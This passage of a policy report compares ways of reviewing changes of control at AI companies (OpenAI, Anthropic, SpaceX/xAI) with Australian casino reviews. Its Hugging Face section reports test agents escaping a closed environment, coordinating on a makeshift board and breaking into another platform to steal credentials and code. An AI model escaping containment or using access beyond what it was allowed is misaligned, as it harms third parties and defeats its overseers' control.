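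Two other clauses contain smaller triggers. Clause 11 requires the Foundation to give advance notice of material changes to the safety committee's authority, but it doesn't set a number of days. Clause 9 requires that the attorney general promptly receive the contract that gives the committee its approval right, along with any material amendments, but he might not see the amendments until after the parties have agreed to them.

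| Kind of event | Example elsewhere | OpenAI's memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership threshold | UK bands of 10%, 20%, 30% and 50%; FINRA's 25% | 21 days' notice of a "change of control", with no percentage |
| Shift in votes | EU Transparency Directive | 21 days' notice of amendments that weaken the Class N shares |
| Board change | UK approval of bank chairs and chief executives | No notice |
| Charter amendment | Charity Commission consent to new purposes | 21 days' notice of a change to the mission or to Class N rights |
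| New facts about a person | ECB reassessment of directors | No notice |

Under Clause 20, a notice must include all the material facts. An incomplete notice does not count as filed, so it does not start the 21-day notice period. Suppose the Foundation emails a notice of a merger at 6 p.m. on Friday, January 8, 2027. Because it arrives after 5 p.m., it counts as filed on Monday, January 11, and the Foundation could consent on February 1. But if the notice left out a side agreement about voting, and the Foundation supplied it on January 27, the 21 days would start then and end on February 17. The agreement doesn't specify who decides whether a missing fact was material, so a disagreement would end up in court.

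The same clause lets the attorney general hire experts and recover the reasonable cost of a review from the Foundation. The state can therefore afford good advice on a complicated merger, although the money comes from a charity and not the company. Reimbursement covers only transactions that need 21 days' notice, so the memorandum provides no money for experts to look into anything else at OpenAI.

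The memorandum also sets a light schedule of meetings and reports. Senior people from the company must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee twice a year. The parties agree an agenda beforehand, and OpenAI must provide timely information about its operations. The company must also publish a report on progress towards its mission at least once a year. None of this is periodic recertification, because no approval expires and the attorney general has no decision to make at the end of a meeting.

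### What the state can do after a notice

The attorney general can demand more information, take expert advice and try to talk the Foundation out of the transaction. If he thinks OpenAI has broken the memorandum, he can take the dispute to San Francisco Superior Court. He also keeps his older powers over charities. According to Not For Private Gain, the attorneys general could in principle intervene if the Foundation's directors failed to remove company directors who were undermining the mission, or if the safety committee allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons. California also agreed not to object to the restructuring on the condition that OpenAI had left out no material fact, so the state might have grounds to reopen the whole deal if OpenAI had omitted one.

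But the memorandum does not let the attorney general refuse a new controller, freeze its votes or order it to sell, and it requires no fit-and-proper test. The clause on costs refers to his "making the determination", yet no clause defines that determination or gives it legal force. To stop a transaction, he would have to persuade a judge, probably by arguing that the Foundation's directors were breaching their duties to the charity.

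Three weeks is not long to prepare such a case. Delaware's review of OpenAI's restructuring took more than a year, from October 9, 2024, to October 28, 2025, and the state hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis for it, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). A merger would raise fewer questions, but a state starting from nothing would still struggle to prepare in three weeks. Advance notice also matters because an attorney general's authority over OpenAI comes mainly from supervising the Foundation. If the Foundation gave up control, the state would lose much of its right to ask questions about the company, so notice afterwards would be nearly useless.

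Delaware's conditions are almost the same. Its attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. She secured the Foundation's right to appoint and remove directors, the safety committee's powers, a second director who serves only on the Foundation's board, and advance notice of significant governance changes. The notice covers everything on California's list except a headquarters move, according to Not For Private Gain's *Sept 2026 update* (2026). OpenAI's companies are incorporated in Delaware wherever their offices are, so a move matters less to the state.

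### The first year

By September 2026, none of the events that require notice was known to have happened, so there was no public evidence of how well the notice clause works. Its first test may be OpenAI's stock market listing, reportedly planned for 2027 or sooner, if the listing involves any change to the Class N shares.

The clauses that outsiders could check were mostly those with dates. The restructuring gave the Foundation a year to have at least one director, besides the chair of the safety committee, who did not also sit on the company's board. In July 2026 it appointed two finance executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, but put them on both boards. Each runs a company that is a significant customer of OpenAI, and neither appointment required notice to the state. On September 9, seven weeks before the deadline, the Foundation named Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, as a Foundation-only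 director.

Christiano's appointment satisfied the clause but didn't change the balance of the board. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still serve on both boards, and they can outvote the other two every time. The *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics published to mark the first anniversary, concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not the intent. It called the appointment a public relations move during an uproar over safety. That may be unfair to Christiano, whose views on AI risk make him an awkward choice for a company that only wants good publicity.

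The report card's most relevant complaint is about personal interests. About two months after signing the memorandum, OpenAI agreed to a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held shares. Altman has more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI, according to evidence from Elon Musk's lawsuit against him. Such stakes are not misconduct in themselves, and OpenAI had promised policies on conflicts of interest, though it has not published the details. A regulator with an ECB-style trigger would have had a reason to reassess these people, but under the memorandum the same facts did not trigger a review.

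Not For Private Gain checked 20 commitments shortly before Christiano's appointment. It found OpenAI compliant on five and presumed it compliant on eight more, including the notice clause and the meetings, because nothing suggested otherwise. It rated three as potentially noncompliant, one as partly met and one as uncertain. The other two were not yet due, including the first yearly report, due around the end of October. An outsider could confirm compliance with only a quarter of the list. The attorney general can see more, but the public cannot know how often the meetings take place or what he learns there.

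OpenAI can point to some evidence that the Foundation exercises control. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and had caused other delays by requesting more data. He said that nobody at the company had pushed back. This is the best evidence so far that the Foundation can say no to the company, although the committee's reasons and the models involved are not public. Critics answer that the committee is made up of part-time directors and has no dedicated staff that outsiders can identify. They also cite Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards and testified that the company "ensures safety" while the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization".

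### The Hugging Face incident

The list did not include the most serious event of the year. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets. About 700 agents took part in the attack, which lasted roughly two and a half days. They stole internal credentials and copied private code, and Hugging Face found that five customer datasets had been accessed, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

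Not For Private Gain pieces together the earlier warnings from OpenAI's reports and the press. Agents had been exchanging messages on an improvised board since May 12. On June 27, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it was not required. The agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and the company patched it and resumed its cybersecurity tests three days later. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were behind the attack, and did so only after Hugging Face had gone public.

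None of this involved a change of control, a charter amendment or a move out of California, so the Foundation did not have to notify the state. Seventy days passed between the first messages and OpenAI's disclosure on July 21. A quarterly meeting may have fallen in that period, but the memorandum does not require OpenAI to report incidents at those meetings. California has a separate law on incident reports, and an agreement about corporate control would be an odd place to require them. But the incident bears directly on control, because the Foundation's main remaining job is to oversee safety. It is not public whether the Foundation's committee knew about the earlier warnings. A trigger for serious safety failures could have obliged the state to ask. Without one, the attorney general had to choose to open an investigation.

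Attorney General Rob Bonta did so in September and served a subpoena on September 30, as the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) announced the next day. Progress seems to have been slow. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered with publicly available information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. Clause 20's right to "request and promptly receive" information would have been useful, but it applies only to the listed transactions.

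Bonta sued the Foundation and the company on November 16. He relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law, which covers harm to a community's shared rights. He could have brought the same claims without the memorandum. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its precautions. The state also says the company admitted to the attorney general's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua.

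OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He has a point, since models from Anthropic and Meta have also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. However, Not For Private Gain judges OpenAI's case the most serious. Pusateri also said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from their instructions, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

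The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up profits from the alleged violations and pay penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for a company of this size. The total could be much larger if the court counted each user OpenAI misled as a violation. The orders matter more than the money, but they would govern how OpenAI tests its models and leave the Foundation's board unchanged.

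The case has barely begun. On November 22 Bonta was still explaining in his newsletter why he had filed it, according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*. Delaware is at an earlier stage. Baker (2026) reported on November 2, in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, that the state's Department of Justice had served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI, and no lawsuit from the state had become public by late November. Delaware could still examine how well the Foundation's directors have supervised the company. That would be the first official review of OpenAI's controller since the restructuring, and it would have happened because the state chose to start it.

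## Which changes of control at AI companies would each method catch?

California based its list of events on the special shares held by OpenAI's nonprofit. Anthropic and SpaceX are controlled through different arrangements, so the same list would miss most of the changes of control that could happen at either company.

### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. It sold about 980 million shares at $83 each (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026), and the price rose more than 34% on the first day (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). The buyers got Class A shares with one vote each. Two other classes, each consisting of a single share, carry control of the company.

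The Class T share belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company. The trust elects and removes four of the seven directors. It cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, but its four directors are a majority of the board.

The Class F share belongs to Founder LLC, whose members are seven of Anthropic's founders, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela, the president. It carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors, as Wang, Kerber and Dastin reported for Reuters. Each member has one vote inside the LLC, so any four of them can direct the share, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. If the members cannot agree, the share's votes are cast in proportion to everyone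 else's, according to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), so the public shareholders in effect decide.

Neither share has any economic value. The seven founders also own about 1.7 billion Class A shares, based on adding up the holdings listed by Financial Express, which include some options and unvested awards. That was roughly an eighth of the company at the listing price, so the founders have more than half of the general votes with a much smaller stake. A merger or a charter amendment normally needs both the board and the shareholders, so the trust's directors and the founders can each block one, but neither group can force one through.

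The balance of power at Anthropic has shifted more than once. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance and written by lawyers who helped design the trust, described a plan for the trust to elect one, then two, then three of the company's five directors. Anthropic tied these steps to dates and to how much money it had raised, so the trust could gain a board majority on a day when nobody bought a share or cast a vote. A large enough supermajority of investors could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) still described this power as the main difference from OpenAI's structure.

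The first draft of Anthropic's prospectus did not include the founders' Class F share. A later draft did, and Anthropic planned to issue the share immediately before the offering. If the investors' way out by supermajority vote still exists, and the Class F share counts in that vote, no supermajority is possible without the founders. They would then hold a veto that used to belong to the investors as a group.

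### Who controls SpaceX

SpaceX bought xAI, the developer of the Grok models, on February 2, 2026. xAI had already absorbed the social network X. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes both as deals between "entities under common control", because Elon Musk controlled all of them.

SpaceX's Class A shares have one vote each and its Class B shares have ten. Before the company listed in June, Musk had 85.1% of the combined votes and 93.6% of the Class B shares. The Class B holders elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, which is five of eight. They alone can remove Musk as a director, chairman or chief executive. According to Fortune (2026), public pension officials objected that, "as a mathematical matter", he can be fired only if he votes against himself.

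Musk obtained some of those votes without buying anything. In January 2026 the board granted him a billion Class B shares, which he keeps only if SpaceX reaches a series of market values and establishes a colony of at least a million people on Mars. In March it granted him another 302 million, which depend partly on building enormous data centres away from Earth. He can vote all of these shares before the conditions are met. Without the two grants, his share of the votes, calculated from the filing's ownership table, would be about 81.5%, between three and four percentage points lower.

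The listing barely diluted Musk. SpaceX offered up to about 639 million new Class A shares (SpaceX, *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors*, 2026), which would have brought him down to roughly 84%. If SpaceX then issued every Class A share its charter authorises, about 36 billion in all, and Musk neither bought nor sold any shares, he would still have about 59%.

### Five events, two methods

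The comparison uses two hypothetical laws. The first has a broad list of triggers. A company must report any purchase of control, any person or entity whose share of the votes crosses 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% by any route, any change of director, and any charter amendment. The second has no triggers, and the regulator reviews every controller on January 1 every second year. These reviews could fall in even or odd years, so the table shows the wait under each schedule, to the nearest half month. A trigger should fire if an event puts new people in control or gives an existing controller new powers.

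| Event | Which trigger fires | Should it? | Wait if reviews fall in even years | Wait if reviews fall in odd years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's board replaced, November 2023 | Change of director | Yes | 1½ months | 13½ months |
| SpaceX buys xAI, February 2026 | Purchase of control | For notice, not approval | 23 months | 11 months |
| SpaceX lists, June 2026 | Charter amendment | Yes, for the rule on removing Musk | 18½ months | 6½ months |
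| OpenAI adds two directors, July 2026 | Change of director | No | 17½ months | 5½ months |
| Founder LLC gets its Anthropic share, November 2026 | 50% of votes; charter amendment | Yes | 13½ months | 1½ months |

For the same five events, the average wait is nearly 15 months on one calendar and under eight on the other. Five events are too few to say much about the typical wait, but the gap shows how much the wait depends on the calendar's start date.

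Of all these events, a rule about shares handles OpenAI's 2023 crisis worst. The nonprofit's board controlled the whole group, and a nonprofit has no shareholders, so no ownership percentage changed. The four events in OpenAI's later agreement with California would not have covered the crisis either. The even-year schedule would have brought a review about six weeks later, but the reviewer would have found a board that OpenAI was still rebuilding, and would not have returned for two years. The list of officers would have shown the same chief executive as before, with no sign of the crisis.

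The merger with xAI is the only one of the five events that looks like an ordinary takeover, so a rule limited to purchases would probably have triggered a review only for this deal, even though it left Musk in charge. The Korean method of tracing ownership up to a person identifies Musk both before and after the merger, and a fit-and-proper test would have given the same result both times.

A regulator might still have wanted notice of the merger, even with no new person to vet, because it combined a leading AI developer with the government's main launch provider. In 2025 SpaceX launched 11 of the 12 medium and heavy missions in the US national security launch programme, and all five of NASA's crew and cargo flights to the International Space Station.

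The sale of shares when SpaceX listed did not affect control of the company, but the charter that took effect with the listing did, because it contains the rule on removing Musk. Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, read about this beforehand and approved the prospectus for European investors, but its approval covers only whether the document is complete, comprehensible and consistent. BaFin had no say over whether Musk should have this much power.

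A trigger for every board appointment would raise a false alarm over the two directors who joined OpenAI in July 2026, because two new directors cannot outvote the rest of the board. The only obvious reason to review them is their companies' business with OpenAI, and a trigger for new facts about a person would cover that better.

Founder LLC rightly sets off two triggers at once. The regulator would hardly have needed them to learn about the LLC, though, because reporters had described it in September, two months before the listing, and securities law already requires companies to disclose this kind of thing when they sell shares to the public. A trigger that required approval would also have let the regulator delay the change. Under either calendar, the scheduled review would have come after investors had paid $81.3 billion for shares on the understanding that the founders would have their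 50.1%, which is a bad time to start reviewing whether they should have it. Triggers are more useful for learning about changes at a private company, as OpenAI still is, or inside a body such as an LLC or a trust.

### Why 50.1% never crosses a threshold again

An ordinary founder's percentage of the vote falls as the company issues shares. In the earlier example, Ana lost her majority when her company sold just 11 new shares. Anthropic instead fixed the Class F share's percentage of the vote, so its number of votes adjusts.

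The Class F share casts about 1.004 votes for every vote cast by the other shares, which gives it 50.1% of the total. If Anthropic issues enough voting shares to double the other votes from 1,000 to 2,000, the Class F share's votes rise from 1,004 to 2,008, which is still 50.1%. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports that Anthropic told investors these votes do not depend on the founders' economic stake and will not be diluted.

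A voting threshold therefore triggers a review when Anthropic issues the share, and not again until the share expires. The voting percentage would stay the same even if the founders sold much of their stock or Anthropic issued billions of new shares. Between those two dates, the only changes that matter are in the LLC's membership. A founder leaves the LLC by quitting Anthropic, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for cause. The share begins to expire when no more than two founders or their successors remain, and a transition period follows. The word "successors" suggests that some future members may not be founders.

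| Members of Founder LLC | Votes needed to direct the share | Possible deadlock |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | No |
| 6 | 4 | 3–3 |
| 5 | 3 | No |
| 4 | 3 | 2–2 |
| 3 | 2 | No |
| 2 or fewer | The share starts to expire | |

The first departure leaves the number of people needed at four, although it makes a tie possible. The second lowers it to three, and the fourth to two. Two people could then direct a majority of the votes in a company worth more than a trillion dollars, without anyone having bought or sold a share.

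Dividing the 50.1% among the members does not help much. Each of seven members would have 7.2%, and each of three would have 16.7%. Under the British thresholds, each member would cross 10% when the LLC shrank to five members, with 10.02% each, but none would reach 20% even if it shrank to three. The regulator would record a few small minority holders, though any three of five members, or any two of three, could control the shareholder vote.

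A percentage rule is even less likely to catch the trust, because the trust's share has no general votes and so counts as zero, even though whoever holds it picks most of the board. New York's ownership form, which uses a 50% threshold for public companies, might list Founder LLC if the state counts votes, but it would probably leave out the trust. Control of the trust can also change without a transfer of its share, because the trustees can change. Anthropic, for example, announced that Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, had become a trustee. One new trustee out of five does not change control, but three would if the trustees decide by majority.

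Even the end of the founders' share may not produce a clear event. After it ends, Anthropic's directors will serve staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Replacing a majority of the board would then take at least two annual elections, and neither would look decisive on its own.

### How long a change waits

If a regulator reviews a controller every *T* months, and a change is equally likely to happen at any time between two reviews, the change will go unreviewed for *T* ÷ 2 months on average and *T* months at most. A two-year cycle therefore has an average delay of 12 months and a maximum of 24, while a five-year cycle has an average of 30 months and a maximum of 60.

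If triggers catch a fraction *p* of changes at once and the rest wait for the next review, the average wait falls to (1 − *p*) × *T* ÷ 2, where *T* is the time between reviews. With triggers that catch 80% of changes and a review every two years, the average wait is 0.2 × 12 = 2.4 months.

| Changes that triggers catch at once | Average wait, two-year cycle | Average wait, five-year cycle |
|---|---|---|
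| None (schedule only) | 12 months | 30 months |
| 60% | 4.8 months | 12 months |
| 80% | 2.4 months | 6 months |
| 90% | 1.2 months | 3 months |

A five-year review cycle with a mediocre list of triggers finds changes of control as quickly, on average, as a two-year cycle with no triggers. Raising the share of changes that triggers catch from 80% to 90% halves the average wait for a review, as would halving the time between scheduled reviews. With triggers but no schedule, there is no deadline for finding the changes that triggers miss, so the formula gives no average wait.

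Four in five changes have no wait, and the rest wait a year on average, so the 2.4-month average is useful only for comparing rules.

It also depends on some generous assumptions. The 80% is an illustration, since nobody has measured what share of changes of control at AI companies a good list would catch. "At once" means the regulator learns of the change straight away, though it may take months to decide what to do.

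Honest reporting matters most. If companies report only three-quarters of trigger events, the share caught drops from 80% to 60% and the average wait doubles to 4.8 months. The unreported events are also unlikely to be a random sample, because people with something to hide have the most reason to keep quiet. A secret agreement on how founders will vote could be the change the regulator most needs to know about, though a late or missing notice about a routine appointment does little harm.

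Owners can also exploit a fixed schedule by making a change the day after a review, so that it goes unreviewed for the full 24 months. If everyone whose change escapes the triggers did this, the average delay would again be 4.8 months. Both problems together would raise it to 9.6 months, which would erase most of the improvement from the triggers. Unannounced review dates would make this tactic less effective, but companies could no longer plan for their reviews.

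The formula also assumes that a review always finds what has changed. If reviewers missed half of the remaining changes each time, the average wait would be 36 months rather than 12, because some changes would go unnoticed through two or three reviews. Inattentive officials working through a checklist could easily miss that many. In the Korean cases, reviewers were looking for convictions already on record, which are much easier to find than a side agreement inside an LLC.

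### Wording a trigger to follow power

Company lawyers already write rules that don't depend on share counts, because founders need them to keep super-voting shares out of other hands. Under SpaceX's charter, a Class B share generally becomes an ordinary one-vote share on any "Transfer". That includes sales, gifts, pledges, involuntary transfers, and binding agreements that pass "voting control over such share by proxy or otherwise", even if the owner keeps the share. A government could borrow that language. Proxies are relevant to AI companies because Dario Amodei's reported holding in Anthropic includes shares that he votes under proxies.

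The SpaceX definition would still miss Ben's departure in the earlier example, which transferred nothing to Ana. His shares simply lost their extra votes. A trigger that catches her has to start from the result. One way to do it is to make each company keep a short statement on file that answers four questions:

1. Who can elect or remove a majority of the directors?
2. Who can remove the chief executive?
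3. Who can decide a shareholder vote alone, or block one?
4. If any answer is a trust, company or other body, who are its members, and how many of them does it take to decide?

The company would have to notify the regulator within a few days if the true answer to any of the first three questions changed, for any reason. For the fourth, it would have to give notice when fewer people were needed to make a decision, or when people the regulator had never reviewed made up half of the body. Counting from the last review, rather than over a fixed period such as a year, would stop a company from replacing its board two seats at a time without giving notice.

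| | SpaceX | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of directors | Musk | The trust | The Foundation |
| Chief executive | Musk | The board | The company's board |
| Shareholder vote | Musk | Founder LLC | Nobody alone |
| People needed to decide | 1 | 3 of 5 trustees, if by majority; 4 of 7 founders | 6 of 11 Foundation directors |

This wording gets most of the earlier cases right. Ana's majority, the creation of Founder LLC, the second departure from it and a transfer of the trust's share would all count. OpenAI's new board in 2023 would count because most of its members were new, but the two appointments of July 2026 would not. The SpaceX listing would count only if the charter changed who could remove Musk. The xAI merger would not count, because Musk was the answer to every question before and after it. A government that wanted to hear about it would need a separate rule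 on mergers between companies with the same controller.

Another gap is a change that helps an existing controller keep control for longer. In October 2026 Meta announced a stock split that would give shareholders new non-voting shares. Such shares let a company raise money or pay staff without diluting its founder's voting power, and a shareholder has sued, according to The Legal 500. Mark Zuckerberg already controls Meta, so all four answers would stay the same, only for longer. A trigger could list charter changes and share issues that protect an existing controller from dilution, but a scheduled review suits this case better because it recurs however long the controller stays.

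The four questions also cover only legal powers, and the employees and investors who forced OpenAI's board to back down in 2023 had no legal power over it. SpaceX has a contract to supply Anthropic with computing power for $1.25 billion a month, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). That may give Musk some leverage over a rival, but Anthropic's answers would not mention him. The law could require the statement to include large contracts, but that would bring in every big cloud provider, chipmaker and lender. It would be better to add only contracts that let a supplier appoint a director or veto a company decision.

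## Do scheduled reviews find unfit controllers?

Korea's reviews mostly look for convictions on record, so they provide little evidence of how well scheduled reviews find hidden misconduct. Australian casinos are a better test because Victoria and New South Wales require their regulators to re-examine casino operators at set intervals, and public inquiries later investigated the same operators in depth, covering many of the same years.

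The reviews mainly concern the company that holds the licence, but they also cover its "associates", meaning directors, managers and shareholders with significant influence over the casino. The most important associate was James Packer, whose family company was the largest shareholder in Crown Resorts, which owned casinos in Melbourne and Perth.

### How Crown passed in 2018

Crown's licence for the only casino in Victoria runs until 2050, according to the state's current regulator, the Victorian Gambling and Casino Control Commission (VGCCC), so a scheduled review is not a renewal. The law required the regulator to form an opinion, at least every five years, on whether Crown was still suitable, obeyed the gambling laws and honoured its contracts with the state, and whether it was in the public interest for the licence to continue. Crown kept its licence through five of these reviews between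 1997 and 2013.

The regulator at the time, the Victorian Commission for Gambling and Liquor Regulation (VCGLR), started the next review in June 2017. According to the VCGLR's *Sixth Review of the Casino Operator and Licence* (2018), a dedicated team searched the regulator's files, credit and police records, and the press. It read board papers, visited the casino, consulted other agencies and travelled to Singapore to compare the casinos there. PwC, the accounting firm, examined Crown's finances and spent a limited time on its risk management. The review received only five written public submissions, including an 86-page one from Crown. Much of the other material also came from Crown, including staff presentations and interviews with four of its directors and executives.

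To check compliance, the regulator listed 199 legal and contractual obligations and asked Crown to state in writing whether it had met each one. Crown said it had met them all. The regulator audited five answers at random and found one was wrong, because Crown had reported some corporate changes late. It then audited ten more, found no errors, and accepted the rest. If those 15 were typical, about 13 of the 199 answers were wrong. The audit had only a 7.5% chance of covering any particular obligation.

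The regulator reported in July 2018 that Crown was suitable and its licence should continue. But it criticised the company, especially over problem gambling and weak internal controls, and made 20 recommendations. The Premier of Victoria released the findings and said the government expected Crown to carry out the recommendations so that these matters would not come up at the next review.

### The same questions in 2021

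In February 2021 Victoria appointed Ray Finkelstein, a former federal judge, to run a royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry. Its terms of reference included the same four questions. He reported less than eight months later. The Royal Commission into the Casino Operator and Licence (2021) answered no to the first three questions and did not need to answer the fourth. Finkelstein called Crown Melbourne's conduct over many years "disgraceful".

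| | Scheduled review, 2018 | Royal Commission, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Casino tax | No issues, apart from an open dispute over poker tournament fees | Crown had underpaid and hidden it |
| Money laundering | Crown generally compliant, but should review its controls | Crown's conduct probably allowed it |
| Dealings with the regulator | Crown generally cooperative | Crown bullied and misled the regulator |
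| Problem gambling | Formal requirements met, but no recent progress | Crown failed many vulnerable customers |
| Suitable to hold the licence | Yes | No |

The tax scheme is the clearest example of what the reviews missed. In 2011 Crown began deducting costs that its own lawyers said it could not, or probably could not, deduct from its casino tax, and it concealed from the regulator what the deductions were. The scheme continued through scheduled reviews in 2013 and 2018, even though the regulator also routinely audited Crown's tax records. By the time Finkelstein reported, Crown had paid back more than A$61.5 million, including interest, and probably owed more.

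Between 2012 and 2016, wealthy Chinese customers moved up to A$160 million to a Crown hotel. The payments were recorded as hotel services but were for gambling. Crown was helping the customers break China's currency laws, and it also broke local laws.

### Why the review missed so much

The first weakness was that the regulator depended on Crown for its evidence. Crown Melbourne's board met for an average of 35 minutes, and its chair took part in only two of 16 meetings between January 2013 and May 2016. The VCGLR admitted that the papers alone could suggest the board was a formality. But the directors it interviewed said the meetings were useful, and it gave their word a lot of weight. Finkelstein later concluded that the board had failed in one of its main duties, making sure the company obeyed the law.

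Those interviews were not on oath. Finkelstein recommended giving the regulator power to question people on oath and demand sworn written statements, and requiring casino operators to make full and frank disclosure. A regulator reviewing an AI company would depend on the company for information in much the same way.

The second weakness was that the regulator left out the results of its investigation into the detention of Crown staff in China. The Chinese authorities detained 19 employees in October 2016, and a court later convicted them over the promotion of gambling. The regulator opened its investigation in July 2017 and meant to include the results in its review. Its first draft, sent to Crown in May 2018, omitted them because a separate team was still working on the case, according to a letter from the VCGLR to Crown's chairman. In June the VCGLR drafted a China section, concluding that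 the detentions were "foreseeable and avoidable" and that the effectiveness of Crown's governance "must be questioned".

That conclusion is missing from the final version. The VCGLR revised its summary, conclusions and recommendations on June 15, after a letter from Crown and a meeting. Four days later, Crown proposed further wording changes to the opening section in a letter headed *Sixth Review of the Casino Operator and Licence* (2018). Showing a company the draft of a critical report is normal and fair. The regulator said it dropped the China findings because Crown had handed over more documents on June 7 and might find others on its back-up tapes, which would take many more months to restore. The review was due on June 30.

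Crown's slowness kept its most serious known problem out of the review. Crown may not have intended this, but Finkelstein found that Crown had generally delayed the regulator's investigations and given it false or misleading information. The regulator also excluded a member of parliament's allegation about unlawful continuous play on gaming machines, because it was investigating that too. More serious allegations are more likely to be under investigation when the deadline arrives, so a review that excludes open investigations will tend to miss the worst cases.

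Money laundering fell into a gap between agencies. The regulator relied heavily on AUSTRAC, the federal financial crime agency, which had the main responsibility for policing it. Andrew Wilkie, the member of parliament who had raised whistleblowers' claims about Crown, complained that the regulator would not investigate money laundering because it considered that a job for others, according to Tasmanian Times' *Victorian Premier advised to ignore Crown licence renewal*.

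Yet the regulator's own review described a customer who had bet A$855 million at Crown between 2005 and 2013 and whom police suspected of large-scale money laundering. Police said he had used several identity documents, including six Australian passports. The regulator had also just fined Crown A$150,000 for poor records on junkets, in which an organiser brings groups of big gamblers to a casino for a commission. Some of the junket agreements did not name the players. On this subject, the regulator seems to have been held back more by reluctance to draw conclusions than by a lack of information.

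Another problem was the regulator's resources, which it wrote had shrunk continually since its creation in 2012. The largest fine it had ever imposed was A$300,000, slightly less than an hour's revenue for Crown's two casinos, and the legal maximum was A$1 million.

Cancelling the licence, however, would have been a huge step. Finkelstein found Crown unsuitable but still recommended against cancelling, partly because closure could cause considerable harm to the state's economy and to innocent people. Business News Australia reported this under the title *Royal Commission deems Crown Melbourne too big to fail* (2021). Under its agreement with Crown, Victoria also needed the company's written consent to cancel or vary the licence on public interest grounds, and it owed Crown compensation for some regulatory actions. There is no direct evidence that these considerations influenced the regulator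 in 2018, but officials who have no usable penalty between a small fine and closing a casino have an obvious reason to find the operator suitable.

### What set off the inquiries

The royal commission followed an inquiry in neighbouring New South Wales, where Crown was building a second casino in Sydney. None of the scheduled reviews set it off. In July 2019 The Age, The Sydney Morning Herald and the television programme 60 Minutes reported that Crown had worked with junket operators linked to organised crime. A few weeks earlier, Packer had agreed to sell almost 20% of Crown Resorts to Melco, a casino company run by Lawrence Ho. Crown's agreements with New South Wales barred dealings with companies tied to Ho's father, Stanley.

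The New South Wales regulator appointed Patricia Bergin, a former judge, that August. She investigated the Melco sale, the press allegations and the arrests in China. Her report, published in February 2021, found that Crown was unfit to run the Sydney casino and that millions of dollars had been laundered through a Crown subsidiary's bank account. Victoria appointed Finkelstein within weeks.

Two of the three causes of the Bergin inquiry were events that a law could list as triggers. A rule on share purchases would cover the Melco sale, and a rule on new facts about a company or its managers would cover the arrests. But an event trigger helps little if the regulator acts slowly. The VCGLR took nine months to open an investigation into the arrests and had still not finished it nearly a year later. The third cause was investigative journalism, which a regulator cannot schedule and which depended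 on people inside Crown who were willing to talk.

### James Packer's influence

In 2018 Packer's family company, Consolidated Press Holdings (CPH), controlled 46% of the votes in Crown Resorts. The VCGLR recognised that this was enough for effective control. Packer had joined and left the boards at various times, most recently resigning in March 2018, so the regulator asked whether his absences were a problem.

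Crown's executive chairman, John Alexander, answered that Packer had stayed engaged throughout. Alexander spoke to him regularly, and Packer talked directly to other directors and senior executives. Packer had started the company's change of strategy in 2016, and the boards had agreed to it. It sounds as though he could run the company without sitting on its board. But Alexander stressed the quality of the independent directors, and one of them, John Horvath, said that Packer respected their views. The regulator interviewed four people about governance, not including Packer, and concluded that the boards and committees had "well mediated" his influence.

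Bergin reached the opposite view. She found that the influence of Packer and CPH had encouraged Crown to put profit ahead of other considerations. Crown also kept giving Packer confidential information after he left the board, under a written protocol that it ended only in October 2020, during her inquiry. Finkelstein looked at the question more briefly, mainly through the evidence of Crown's directors, which he said confirmed her findings.

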